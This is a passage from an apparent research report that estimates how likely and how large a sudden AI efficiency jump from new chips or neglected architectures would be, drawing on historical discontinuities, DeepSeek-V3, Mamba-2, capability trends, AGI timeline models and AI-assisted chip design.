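| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | New theory allowed a thinner bridge |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | about 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
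| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | New class of material |

The transatlantic flight and the missile followed a pattern that could recur with AI hardware. Planes became faster from 1903 onwards, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. A neglected architecture could likewise improve for years without affecting the field's best results, until a chip had enough memory to run it at full size. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds separately could have predicted the missile's jump. The equivalent for AI would be to track how the performance of neglected designs scales with the number of operations, before any chip runs them well.

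A jump of this kind requires a chip that removes most of the hardware penalty at once. If the penalty for the hypothetical design in the first section fell a little each year, the design would catch up with the transformer and then slowly pull ahead.

Several of the ten events were poor investments. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. Similarly, a noise-based chip could use far less energy per image, as projected, without making images much cheaper.

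### What the study implies about AI

AI Impacts calculates that the average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps per year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. This figure is biased upward because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to jump. But it may be too low for modern technology, because some of the trends go back thousands of years and most of the jumps happened after 1800.

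A larger problem is that this figure is for jumps worth 100 years of progress. At threefold growth per year, such a jump would be a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which no chip could deliver. The low rate of these jumps is therefore almost no evidence about the chance of a tenfold gain.

AI Impacts also found far more jumps in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a product does its main job. The 16 feature trends had 73 jumps of at least 10 years of progress, including 32 of at least 100 years. The six performance trends had only two, neither of them large. Energy per operation is closer to a feature, while the total cost of a useful answer is closer to overall performance. Six trends are not many, but they suggest that a dramatic gain in one property of a chip will often look smaller when customers measure everything they care about.

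Optical fibre replaced copper in transatlantic cables after 1980, but total bandwidth across the Atlantic never jumped 10 years ahead of its previous trend between 1956 and 2018.

Jumps often accompanied a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. With the 1987 superconductor, for example, the yearly increase in the highest working temperature went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, the first gain from new hardware could matter less than the faster progress that follows.

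AI Impacts has become less sceptical of sudden jumps in progress over time. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate "extremely low" and cites around five verified examples of jumps worth more than about 10 years of progress at the previous rate. After the longer study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

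### AlexNet

In the annual ImageNet competition, teams wrote programs to label photographs. A program got a photograph wrong if its five best guesses did not include the correct label. The best program in 2010 got 28.2% wrong, and in 2011 every team got at least 25% wrong. AlexNet got 16.4% wrong in 2012, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

The size of the jump depends on how the error is measured:

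| Measure of progress | Jump above the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the last two measures more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. None of the results reaches the 10-year threshold. They are also uncertain, because the earlier trend is based on only two previous competitions.

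AlexNet used an existing architecture, the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates LeNet, an early network of this kind, to 1998. AlexNet was much larger than LeNet, and its developers trained it on two GPUs. This fits Hooker's account of a good idea that succeeded only once suitable hardware was available.

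Besides GPUs, AlexNet's developers used newer training methods and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009 that gave a large network enough examples to learn from. Nobody has measured how much of the jump each change caused.

The hardware was also unusually easy to obtain. Manufacturers were already selling GPUs in large numbers for computer games, so a small research team could buy two of them. A new chip built for a neglected architecture would have no such market.

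At threefold yearly growth, a jump of three to six years would require a 27- to 729-fold gain in efficiency. The conversion is rough because the AlexNet figures measure errors, not cost. The transformer's extrapolated 77-fold advantage over the LSTM falls within that range, but the measured gains of the transformer's modern rivals are far below it.

### Mixture of experts and faster links

A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts across many GPUs, so the GPUs have to send each token's data to the chosen experts and collect the results. Faster links between GPUs should therefore favour this design.

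Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, estimated by how much. Their model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They assumed that each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network link that carries 50 GB per second, one exchange takes

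(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 billion ≈ 121 microseconds

The team allowed for two such periods in each of 61 layers, which adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or a limit of about 67 tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs at 900 GB per second, would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

That 18-fold gain is the ratio of the two link speeds. Zhao and colleagues stress that it is theoretical and that they did not test it. In real use, long texts make attention the slowest step, so faster links would help less.

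The dates also suggest that fast links did not make mixture of experts possible. Google announced GLaM, a large model of this type, in December 2021, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, and DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, all before companies had put 72-GPU racks into service. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 whose links NVIDIA had slowed from 900 to 400 GB per second to comply with export rules. Mixture of experts first spread on ordinary GPU servers, and larger racks later made it faster.

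The saving in arithmetic is easier to calculate. The next table combines Zhao and colleagues' figures for training operations per token with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates the index by combining results from many tests into one scale.

| Model | Type | Operations per token (billions) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 250 | 133.1 |
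| Qwen2.5-72B | Dense | 394 | 129.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Dense | 2,448 | 129.0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts models match dense ones with about a tenth of the computation. This is true when DeepSeek-V3 is compared with Llama, but Qwen needs only 1.6 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3. Llama and Qwen are both dense and had almost the same score, even though Llama needs six times as many operations as Qwen. Most of the tenfold saving therefore comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with an inefficient dense model. The three models also had different training data, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than an equal-compute experiment.

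### How DeepSeek fitted V3 to its chips

Zhao and colleagues describe several parts of DeepSeek-V3 as responses to the limits of the H800. One part restricts which experts a token can use. The model has 256 selectable experts, and its router picks eight for each token. Each server used in training had eight GPUs, which could exchange about 160 GB per second with one another but only about 40 GB per second each with other servers. The team divided the experts into eight groups, put each group on one server, and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers.

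If a token's experts were chosen at random, they would be on 5.3 of the eight servers on average. The limit of four therefore cuts the slow traffic by about a quarter, or by half for a token whose experts would otherwise be on all eight. The drawback is that the router cannot always choose the best combination of experts. The design was clearly adapted to the hardware here, but the gain was modest.

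The other changes had different causes:

- **Smaller cache.** DeepSeek-V3 compresses its key-value cache to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1-405B, a sevenfold reduction. The team made this change to ease the memory limit on generating text.
- **8-bit training.** NVIDIA's chips and software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no open large model had used it. In tests on two smaller models, switching from 16 to 8 bits reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. An existing hardware feature opened this option, which halves the memory for each weight and at best doubles the speed of arithmetic.
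- **Predicting an extra token.** A small added module guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess. The guess is right 80 to 90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. This gain needed no new hardware.

These gains do not multiply into one large improvement, because they affect different limits. Zhao and colleagues also report no result for a version of the model designed without regard to the chip, so the total benefit of fitting V3 to the H800 is unknown.

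The paper ends many of its technical sections with requests to chip makers. For example, the team had to move partial results out of the Tensor Cores to rescale its 8-bit numbers, and asked for chips that do the rescaling inside the Tensor Cores. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already do so for a similar number format. Zhao and colleagues also report that up to 20 of each H800's processors handled communication during training, and they ask for separate circuits to do that work. If manufacturers make these changes, the next chips will suit mixture-of-experts transformers even better.

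### Mamba-2

Mamba, the state-space model from the equal-compute experiments, also had a hardware problem. It uses each token's content to decide what to remember, which makes it better at language. *Swimba* (2026) notes that this design rules out an efficient method that earlier state-space models used. Mamba instead merges updates in pairs but, according to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), cannot use the GPU's matrix units.

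Dao and Gu removed the problem by changing the architecture. In *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), they introduced Mamba-2, whose central update is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

where xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Bₜ controls what the network writes to the state, Cₜ controls what it reads, and aₜ sets how much of the old state survives. The important restriction is that aₜ is a single number. In the original Mamba, different parts of the state could fade at different rates.

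With a single rate, the effect of an earlier token i on the output at token j is

(aⱼ × aⱼ₋₁ × … × aᵢ₊₁) × (CⱼᵀBᵢ) × xᵢ

The middle term compares two lists of numbers, much as attention compares a query with a key. A GPU can calculate this term for many pairs of tokens with one matrix multiplication, then multiply each result by the amount of fading. Comparing every pair in a long text would be slow, so the program divides the text into chunks, uses matrix multiplication inside each chunk, and passes the state from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 1/64 as many comparisons as full attention.

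The survey *Visual Mamba* (2024) reports that the new algorithm ran two to eight times as fast as the original, which was already highly optimised for GPUs. This is consistent with the design of the A100, which does matrix multiplication 16 times as fast as other arithmetic. The speedup applies to only one step of the network, so by Amdahl's law the whole model speeds up by less. *DeMa* (2026), a paper on time-series analysis, describes Mamba-2 as competitive with transformers.

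Chip designers have since begun to work on hardware for the model. *HEMERA* (2026) proposes an accelerator for running Mamba-2 on small devices. Because this chip suits the version that Dao and Gu had changed to fit the GPU, it would not show whether the original Mamba, with its more flexible fading, would have done better on hardware designed for it.

### Looking for jumps in overall AI progress

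If a change of hardware had suddenly made leading models far more efficient, their test scores should have risen faster. They did rise faster from about 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models and found that they fit best with a break at 8 April 2024. The scores rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year afterwards.

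Epoch's 90% range for the date of the speed-up is March 2023 to August 2024, and its range for the size is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch attributes the speed-up to the rise of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and to a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation on four measures. On three of them, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, with a one-off jump between the lines and two to three times as much progress per year afterwards. Those three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks and allows only five attempts and no outside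 tools. A general gain in hardware efficiency would probably have affected all four, although the fourth has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Epoch mentions that companies began to use more computation on each answer, which faster chips and mixture-of-experts models made cheaper. Hardware may therefore have helped indirectly, though Epoch does not list new chips or architectures among its explanations.

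Researchers have found a similar break in data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers human feedback in training, written-out reasoning and an undisclosed technique as possible causes. It favours reasoning but notes that the trend seems to change several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Commenters suggest reinforcement learning and better training data, and neither they nor the post proposes new hardware as a cause.

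OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 on Epoch's index, while the trend for non-reasoning models would have given about 134.3. That trend was rising by about 6.4 points a year, so o1 was about 1.3 years ahead of it. DeepSeek-V3 came out in the same month and scored about 1 point below the trend. Its design was closely matched to its chips, which made it cheap to train, but it did not advance the frontier.

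Only large changes in efficiency would show up clearly in the index. If the recent rise of 14 points a year comes from the tenfold yearly growth in compute and efficiency combined, a tenfold gain in efficiency would add roughly 14 points, which should be easy to see. A twofold gain would add about 4 points, not much more than the 3-point margin of error on the newest leading models. A company could also use the gain to cut its prices, which would not affect the index.

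The frequent changes in leadership are also evidence against a large hidden jump. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position in the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points. A company with a tenfold advantage would probably have stayed ahead longer, unless its rivals copied the design very quickly.

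### Designs that left no trace

All this evidence about deployed systems comes from designs that ran well on the hardware of their time. A design that runs badly on GPUs rarely becomes large enough to enter Epoch's index, and companies seldom publish the ideas they reject.

Zhao and colleagues describe one exception. When DeepSeek-V3's experts return their results, the GPUs send each number in 16 bits. The team tried storing logarithms of the numbers instead. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, a 10-bit version was about as accurate as the 16-bit format, and it would have cut the total traffic between experts by a quarter. But the H800 calculates logarithms and exponentials slowly, and converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication, so the team dropped the idea.

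This is a small, documented example of the hardware lottery, in which a format lost out because it suited the available hardware poorly. Blackwell Ultra computes exponentials faster, so the format may now be worth another try, though the gain would be small.

Larger losses would be harder to find, because developers usually reject ideas early. DeepSeek tests each technique on small models before using it in a full training run. This saves money, but it would eliminate a design whose advantage appears only at large scale. DeepSeek also might never test a design that runs too slowly on its GPUs.

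AI hardware also hasn't changed in kind since 2012. GPUs and TPUs have become much faster, but they are still machines for multiplying matrices. The move from CPUs to GPUs is the only time that AI researchers adopted a different kind of chip on a large scale, and one success is too few to estimate a success rate. If ten other architectures would each have become 100 times as efficient on chips that nobody built, the history of deployed systems would look the same.

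## Forecasting models and expert judgement: how likely, how large and how fast

AI has had only one large change of hardware, so forecasts of another depend on models and judgement. At the growth rates many forecasters use, a tenfold gain in efficiency across the field would bring AI milestones forward by less than a year. The effect would be much larger if a new method needed a thousandth of the compute, or if one company got the new chips before anyone else.

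### Models that extrapolate compute

Many quantitative forecasts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. A new chip paired with a neglected architecture would multiply effective compute again. Forecasters can add such a jump to a model, but they can't use the model to predict whether one will happen.

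*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how these models developed. Early ones estimated how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would need by comparing it with the human brain. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept that approach and added the effect of AI on research:

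1. Divide software and hardware research into many tasks.
2. Estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them.
3. Calculate how much automation and computing power speed up research.
4. Convert the research into better software, with each improvement harder to find than the last.
5. Multiply software efficiency by training compute, and repeat with the new total.

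With Davidson's settings, the model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated versions predict it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's model starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. It extrapolates them to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, allowing for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research. In December 2025, the model put that point in 2029 with the settings that the project's Daniel Kokotajlo preferred. He set his own median date at 2030 out of caution.

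The model's date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend in task length, and few hardware gains would move it as much. Assuming steady exponential growth instead of accelerating growth moved the date from 2029 to 2034. With steady growth at the faster recent rate, a doubling about every four months, the date was 2030.

The project's model leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production, which take longer than software work. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland used his judgement to adjust for this. He raised from 43% to 60% the chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding, partly because faster hardware progress could matter within a year. Kokotajlo also raises the possibility of assigning a fixed chance per year that a new paradigm changes the trend. He expects new paradigms to arrive soon after AI greatly accelerates research.

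### Byrnes's different paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks these trends describe the wrong kind of system. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that large language models will never become AGI and that a different learning algorithm will, using very little compute.

He guesses that training it would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². Ten H100 GPUs running at their peak rate could do that in 23 days.

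Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated design, and people use the same brain for farming, physics and running companies. He concludes that a fairly simple and much more powerful algorithm exists, although nobody has worked out what it is.

His compute estimate comes from an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and counts one operation per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations per second. He expects the real requirement to be lower, because a program can run the brain's algorithm without imitating each neuron. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming GPU from 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

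Imitating hardware in software can require a much faster machine than the original, especially if the imitation is exact. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, but an exact imitation of it had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact imitations worked well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

The brain estimate is very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's report, which Byrnes started from, allows up to 10¹⁵ signals per second and 100 operations per signal, which would require 1,000 times as much compute as Byrnes estimates. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes suspects that some forecasters assumed no major improvement in algorithms.

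His prediction also differs from the hardware lottery because the algorithm he expects is undiscovered and would run on chips that people already own. If he is right, a sudden gain could come without years spent building new hardware. Compute-equivalent gain could not measure it, because on his view no amount of compute would let a language model match the new system.

Byrnes says the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away. He expects that once it does anything impressive, it will need at most about 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He estimates that it will go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in two years or less.

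### Objections to a sudden arrival

One objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but lists ideas that could have come earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and that a proof could still turn out to be short. These examples show that simple ideas can remain undiscovered, but they don't help us estimate how often that happens.

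In a comment on the post, Ryan Greenblatt argues that weaker versions would come first. Developers could combine an early version with language models, train it partly by imitating human text, and run it on the large clusters they already have. He expects someone to automate much of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core leads to quick results. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet developing them took many years. He estimates that even in the game of Go, where one program taught itself to play far better than any person, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much compute.

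Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if a specific obstacle let early versions do impressive things but kept them well below superintelligence for years. He cannot see what that obstacle would be. Greenblatt suggests it could be compute, because early versions might need 1,000 times as much as a brain, and closing that gap would take time.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues from the history of language models that developers quickly find most of the efficiency a method allows. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have increased efficiency about tenfold since 2018, or 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and a correction to how developers balanced model size and data. He calls this weak evidence about a future paradigm.

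He tests the estimate on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2's performance for about $73 of computing time, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. His rough explanation of the 600-fold difference is:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 |

If this is roughly right, much of the recent fall in cost came from data and hardware, and a new architecture would benefit from both. It would also have to compete with transformers that use the same data and chips.

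The main disagreement is about whether an inefficient early version would be useful. If so, companies would pay to scale it up, and progress would speed up over several years. A neglected architecture that needs new hardware fits this pattern better than Byrnes's does, because researchers can run it slowly on GPUs and see its promise before the chip exists.

### What experts expect

Surveys do little to resolve this disagreement. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for a definition based on human occupations. A 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that few respondents had a detailed forecast. The dates also don't show whether respondents expected transformers or something else to reach either milestone.

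Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. This is one person's impression, and he holds the minority view. He adds that many in the majority accept that algorithms could change, but answer every other question about the future as if algorithms will stay the same.

### Why more compute could open up new methods

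Forecasters who extrapolate algorithmic progress usually assume that it would continue at a similar rate whatever happened to compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, questions this assumption. It builds on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest past gains grew with compute.

Some of the apparent progress in algorithmic efficiency came from applying an old discovery at larger scale. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of that slower progress also came from the switch to the transformer.

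This can lower a forecast. If compute stops growing, past efficiency trends will overestimate future progress.

It can also raise a forecast. Forethought groups methods by how much compute researchers need to see their benefit. Past trends reflect only the groups that were within reach at the time. A run of 10³² operations might make methods useful that nobody can detect at today's scale, and there is little reason to expect this new group to resemble earlier ones. Forethought considers it uncertain whether the overall effect is to raise or lower a forecast.

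A hardware penalty could hide a growing advantage for longer. Take the two hypothetical designs from the section on controlled experiments, each level with its rival at 10¹⁷ operations, and give both a hardware penalty of 20 on GPUs:

| | Exponents 0.067 and 0.093 | Exponents 0.050 and 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at 10²⁶ operations | 330× | 6.6× |
| Cost on a GPU, relative to the rival | 0.06 | 3.0 |
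| Compute at which the gain outweighs the penalty | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³¹ |

A design with the larger difference in exponent would be cheaper to train on GPUs even well below the scale of today's largest runs, so it could remain neglected only if nobody had trained it at that scale. The design with the smaller difference would still cost three times as much as the standard architecture on GPUs at 10²⁶ operations, so its 6.6-fold gain would appear only on suitable hardware. A hidden gain of that size is more plausible than one of several hundredfold, though both figures assume the curves stay accurate over nine orders of magnitude.

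### How many years a jump is worth

How much a jump matters depends on how fast effective compute would have grown without it. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to the estimate in the first section. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ. Byrnes quotes Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, and a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

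| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Value of a 10-fold jump | Value of a 1,000-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Byrnes, core learning algorithms only) | 5.3× | 1.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 2.8× (Epoch AI) | 12× | 0.94 years | 2.8 years |
| 3.7× (chosen to give a round total) | 15× | 0.85 years | 2.6 years |
| 4× (Amodei) | 16× | 0.82 years | 2.5 years |
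| 1.9× (Forethought's 13-month doubling), with compute fixed | 1.9× | 3.6 years | 10.8 years |

At 15-fold annual growth, a tenfold jump equals 0.85 years of growth (log 10 ÷ log 15). Even a 1,000-fold jump equals only about 2.6 years, less than the five-year gap between two versions of the AI Futures Project's forecast. Either jump would equal about four times as many years if training compute stopped growing.

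Byrnes warns that forecasters using these growth rates can count the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers have made the system 1.5 times as fast, but the growth in compute already includes that gain. A forecaster might make the same mistake with a new chip and an architecture that matches it, by counting one improvement as both better hardware and better algorithms.

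### Who has the new chips

A new chip would start as a small part of the world's supply. If a share s of spending goes to chips that give k times as much value per dollar, total effective compute rises by a factor of

1 + s(k − 1)

With k = 10 and 15-fold yearly growth, the results are:

| Share of spending on the new chips | Total effective compute | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× | 12 days |
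| 10% | 1.9× | 3 months |
| 50% | 5.5× | 8 months |
| 100% | 10× | 10 months |

If the new chips made up 1% of world spending, the world's total effective compute would barely change. But one developer could hold all of those chips. A start-up that spent its whole budget on them would have as much effective compute as a rival that spent ten times as much on GPUs. A larger company that accounts for 5% of world spending and puts a fifth of its budget into the new chips would have 2.8 times as much effective compute as if it had bought only GPUs, which would put it about five months ahead of the trend.

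These figures hold only if the seller doesn't raise the price. A manufacturer with a much better chip would probably charge more for it and so keep part of the gain.

The same chip is a much larger jump relative to the trend in hardware alone. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys rises 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement equals 8.8 years of progress, close to the 10 years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

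### A small chance each year

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that new hardware gives the whole field a 30-fold jump. The chance of at least one jump within ten years is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

At 15-fold annual growth, a 30-fold jump equals 1.26 years of progress. For a milestone ten years away, an 18% chance of such a jump brings the average forecast date forward by about 0.18 × 1.26 = 0.23 years, or less than three months. The most likely outcome is still no jump. A forecaster who reports only one date could ignore the possibility, but plans for bad surprises should account for it.

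Averaging effective compute instead of dates gives a different result, because a single 30-fold outcome outweighs many ordinary ones. An 18% chance of one such jump raises average effective compute 6.3-fold. Averaging dates is more useful here, since the question is when a capability arrives.

The 2% is an assumption, because AI Impacts' base rate of about 0.1% a year is for much larger jumps and the single switch from CPUs to GPUs is too little evidence for a better estimate. A yearly chance of 0.5% would give a 5% chance within ten years, and 5% a year would give 40%. A 50% chance within 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range, corresponds to about 4.5% a year.

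### From an idea to chips in volume

New hardware takes time to arrive even when its design is sound. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted chip design, calls the process "extremely expensive and slow". Engineers choose an architecture, write the logic, verify it, turn it into a physical layout, and check its power use and heat before sending the design to a factory, a step called tape-out. The Finnish trade publication ETN says in *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?* that an advanced chip takes years of work and costs tens or hundreds of millions of euros.

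The published estimates in earlier sections range from about 18 months for design to two or three years for developing a next-generation chip. A rough timetable for a chip made from ordinary transistors might therefore be:

- **Design and verification:** 24 months.
- **Manufacturing, packaging and correcting the first chips:** 12 months.
- **Software and large training tests:** 12 months beyond the work that engineers can do during the earlier stages.
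- **Expanding production:** 12 months.

The last three figures are assumptions, and the total is five years. Production could take longer if factories or memory suppliers have no spare capacity, and high-bandwidth memory is already scarce. Hooker estimates that hardware made from new materials would take 10 to 20 years.

GPUs would keep improving during those five years. If the number of operations a dollar buys grew by 30% a year, it would be 3.7 times as high by the end. A chip planned to be ten times as cost-effective as today's GPUs would then be only 2.7 times as cost-effective as the GPUs it competed with.

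### Can AI shorten the design stage?

In November 2026, Architect Labs, a Palo Alto start-up, announced that its AI agents had designed a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture.

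The Frostbite chip resembles the case of a neglected architecture getting its own hardware, though it is not an AI accelerator. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, the chip runs programs as interaction nets, which are graphs in which local rules rewrite pairs of connected points. These pairs never overlap, so the chip can process many at once. People chose the test programs and criteria, and AI agents developed the instruction set, compiler and circuits together.

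| Test programs | Performance per watt, relative to the conventional core |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59× |
| 10 used to tune the design | 6.02× |
| 15 kept back for the final test | 3.83× |
| Best of the 15 (two-dimensional convolution) | 23.12× |
| Worst of the 15 (recursive Fibonacci) | 1.15× |

The 3.83-fold result is the fairest summary, because the agents could not tune the design to those programs. It is still a simulated result for a 7 nm chip that nobody has made. The clock speed had already fallen from 800 to 500 megahertz between an early design stage and the final layout. *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the first power estimates were wrong by up to nearly 250%. The agents later brought the estimates within 5% of measurements on the circuit design, but no one can yet compare them with a real chip.

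The baseline is also weak. It is a conventional core that processes instructions in order, and Architect Labs has not named it. Tests against faster kinds of processor are still to come. Hardwareluxx adds that, to be widely used, a processor would need mature software for the new instruction set.

The company's earlier design, Redwood, is more relevant to AI. *Redwood* (2026) reports that two human architects wrote the specification, and an AI system produced everything below it, including the logic, tests and software, in under two weeks. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, describes Redwood as a prototype that runs transformers on an FPGA. An FPGA can show that the logic works, but not how fast or efficient a manufactured version would be.

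Other groups report similar speed. The agents in *Design Conductor 2.0* designed an accelerator for the attention step of text generation in 80 hours. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes general-purpose coding agents that run the whole design process for analogue circuits, while people set the specification and check the results at certain points. Such agents could eventually help with noise-based and oscillator chips, which depend on analogue circuits.

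Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, of NVIDIA and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues on the SIGARCH blog that ideas for chips are no longer scarce. His system proposed workable mechanisms in 95% of 475 attempts at problems from recent research papers, taking 10 to 20 minutes per attempt. He expects design cycles to shrink from months to weeks and evaluation to become the bottleneck. His evidence covers only proposals, which are much easier to produce than manufactured chips.

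Halfacree reports in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* that a Chinese team sent an AI-designed processor for manufacture, but it performed similarly to an Intel 486, a chip about 30 years older.

The next table applies these possibilities to the five-year timetable. It assumes that AI makes design, or both design and software, ten times as fast, and that GPUs improve by 30% a year.

| | Without AI help | Faster design | Faster design and software |
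|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 24 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Manufacturing and corrections | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Software and training tests | 12 months | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Expanding production | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 5 years | 3.2 years | 2.3 years |
| Advantage left from a planned 10× | 2.7× | 4.3× | 5.5× |

Faster design would therefore make a shift earlier and larger. The tenfold speed-up is optimistic for verification, which ETN calls one of the hardest and slowest stages, and better programming cannot eliminate the computer time that large training tests need. Chips for transformers would also benefit, and both Redwood and the *Design Conductor 2.0* accelerator serve that incumbent architecture.

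### Signs that should change a forecast

| Sign | What it would change |
|---|---|
| A neglected design's lead over a well-tuned transformer keeps growing across a thousandfold range of compute | The likely size of the gain |
| Independent testers find that a working chip runs a complete language model at ten times the output per dollar of a current GPU | The size and likelihood of a shift |
| A leading developer trains a large model on such a chip and orders more | The likelihood and timing |
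| The chip's maker reserves large amounts of factory capacity and memory | The timing |
| An AI-designed chip performs about as well after manufacture as it did in simulation | The length of the design stage |
| A small group uses a few GPUs to do something that language models cannot | The likelihood of a shift that needs no new hardware |

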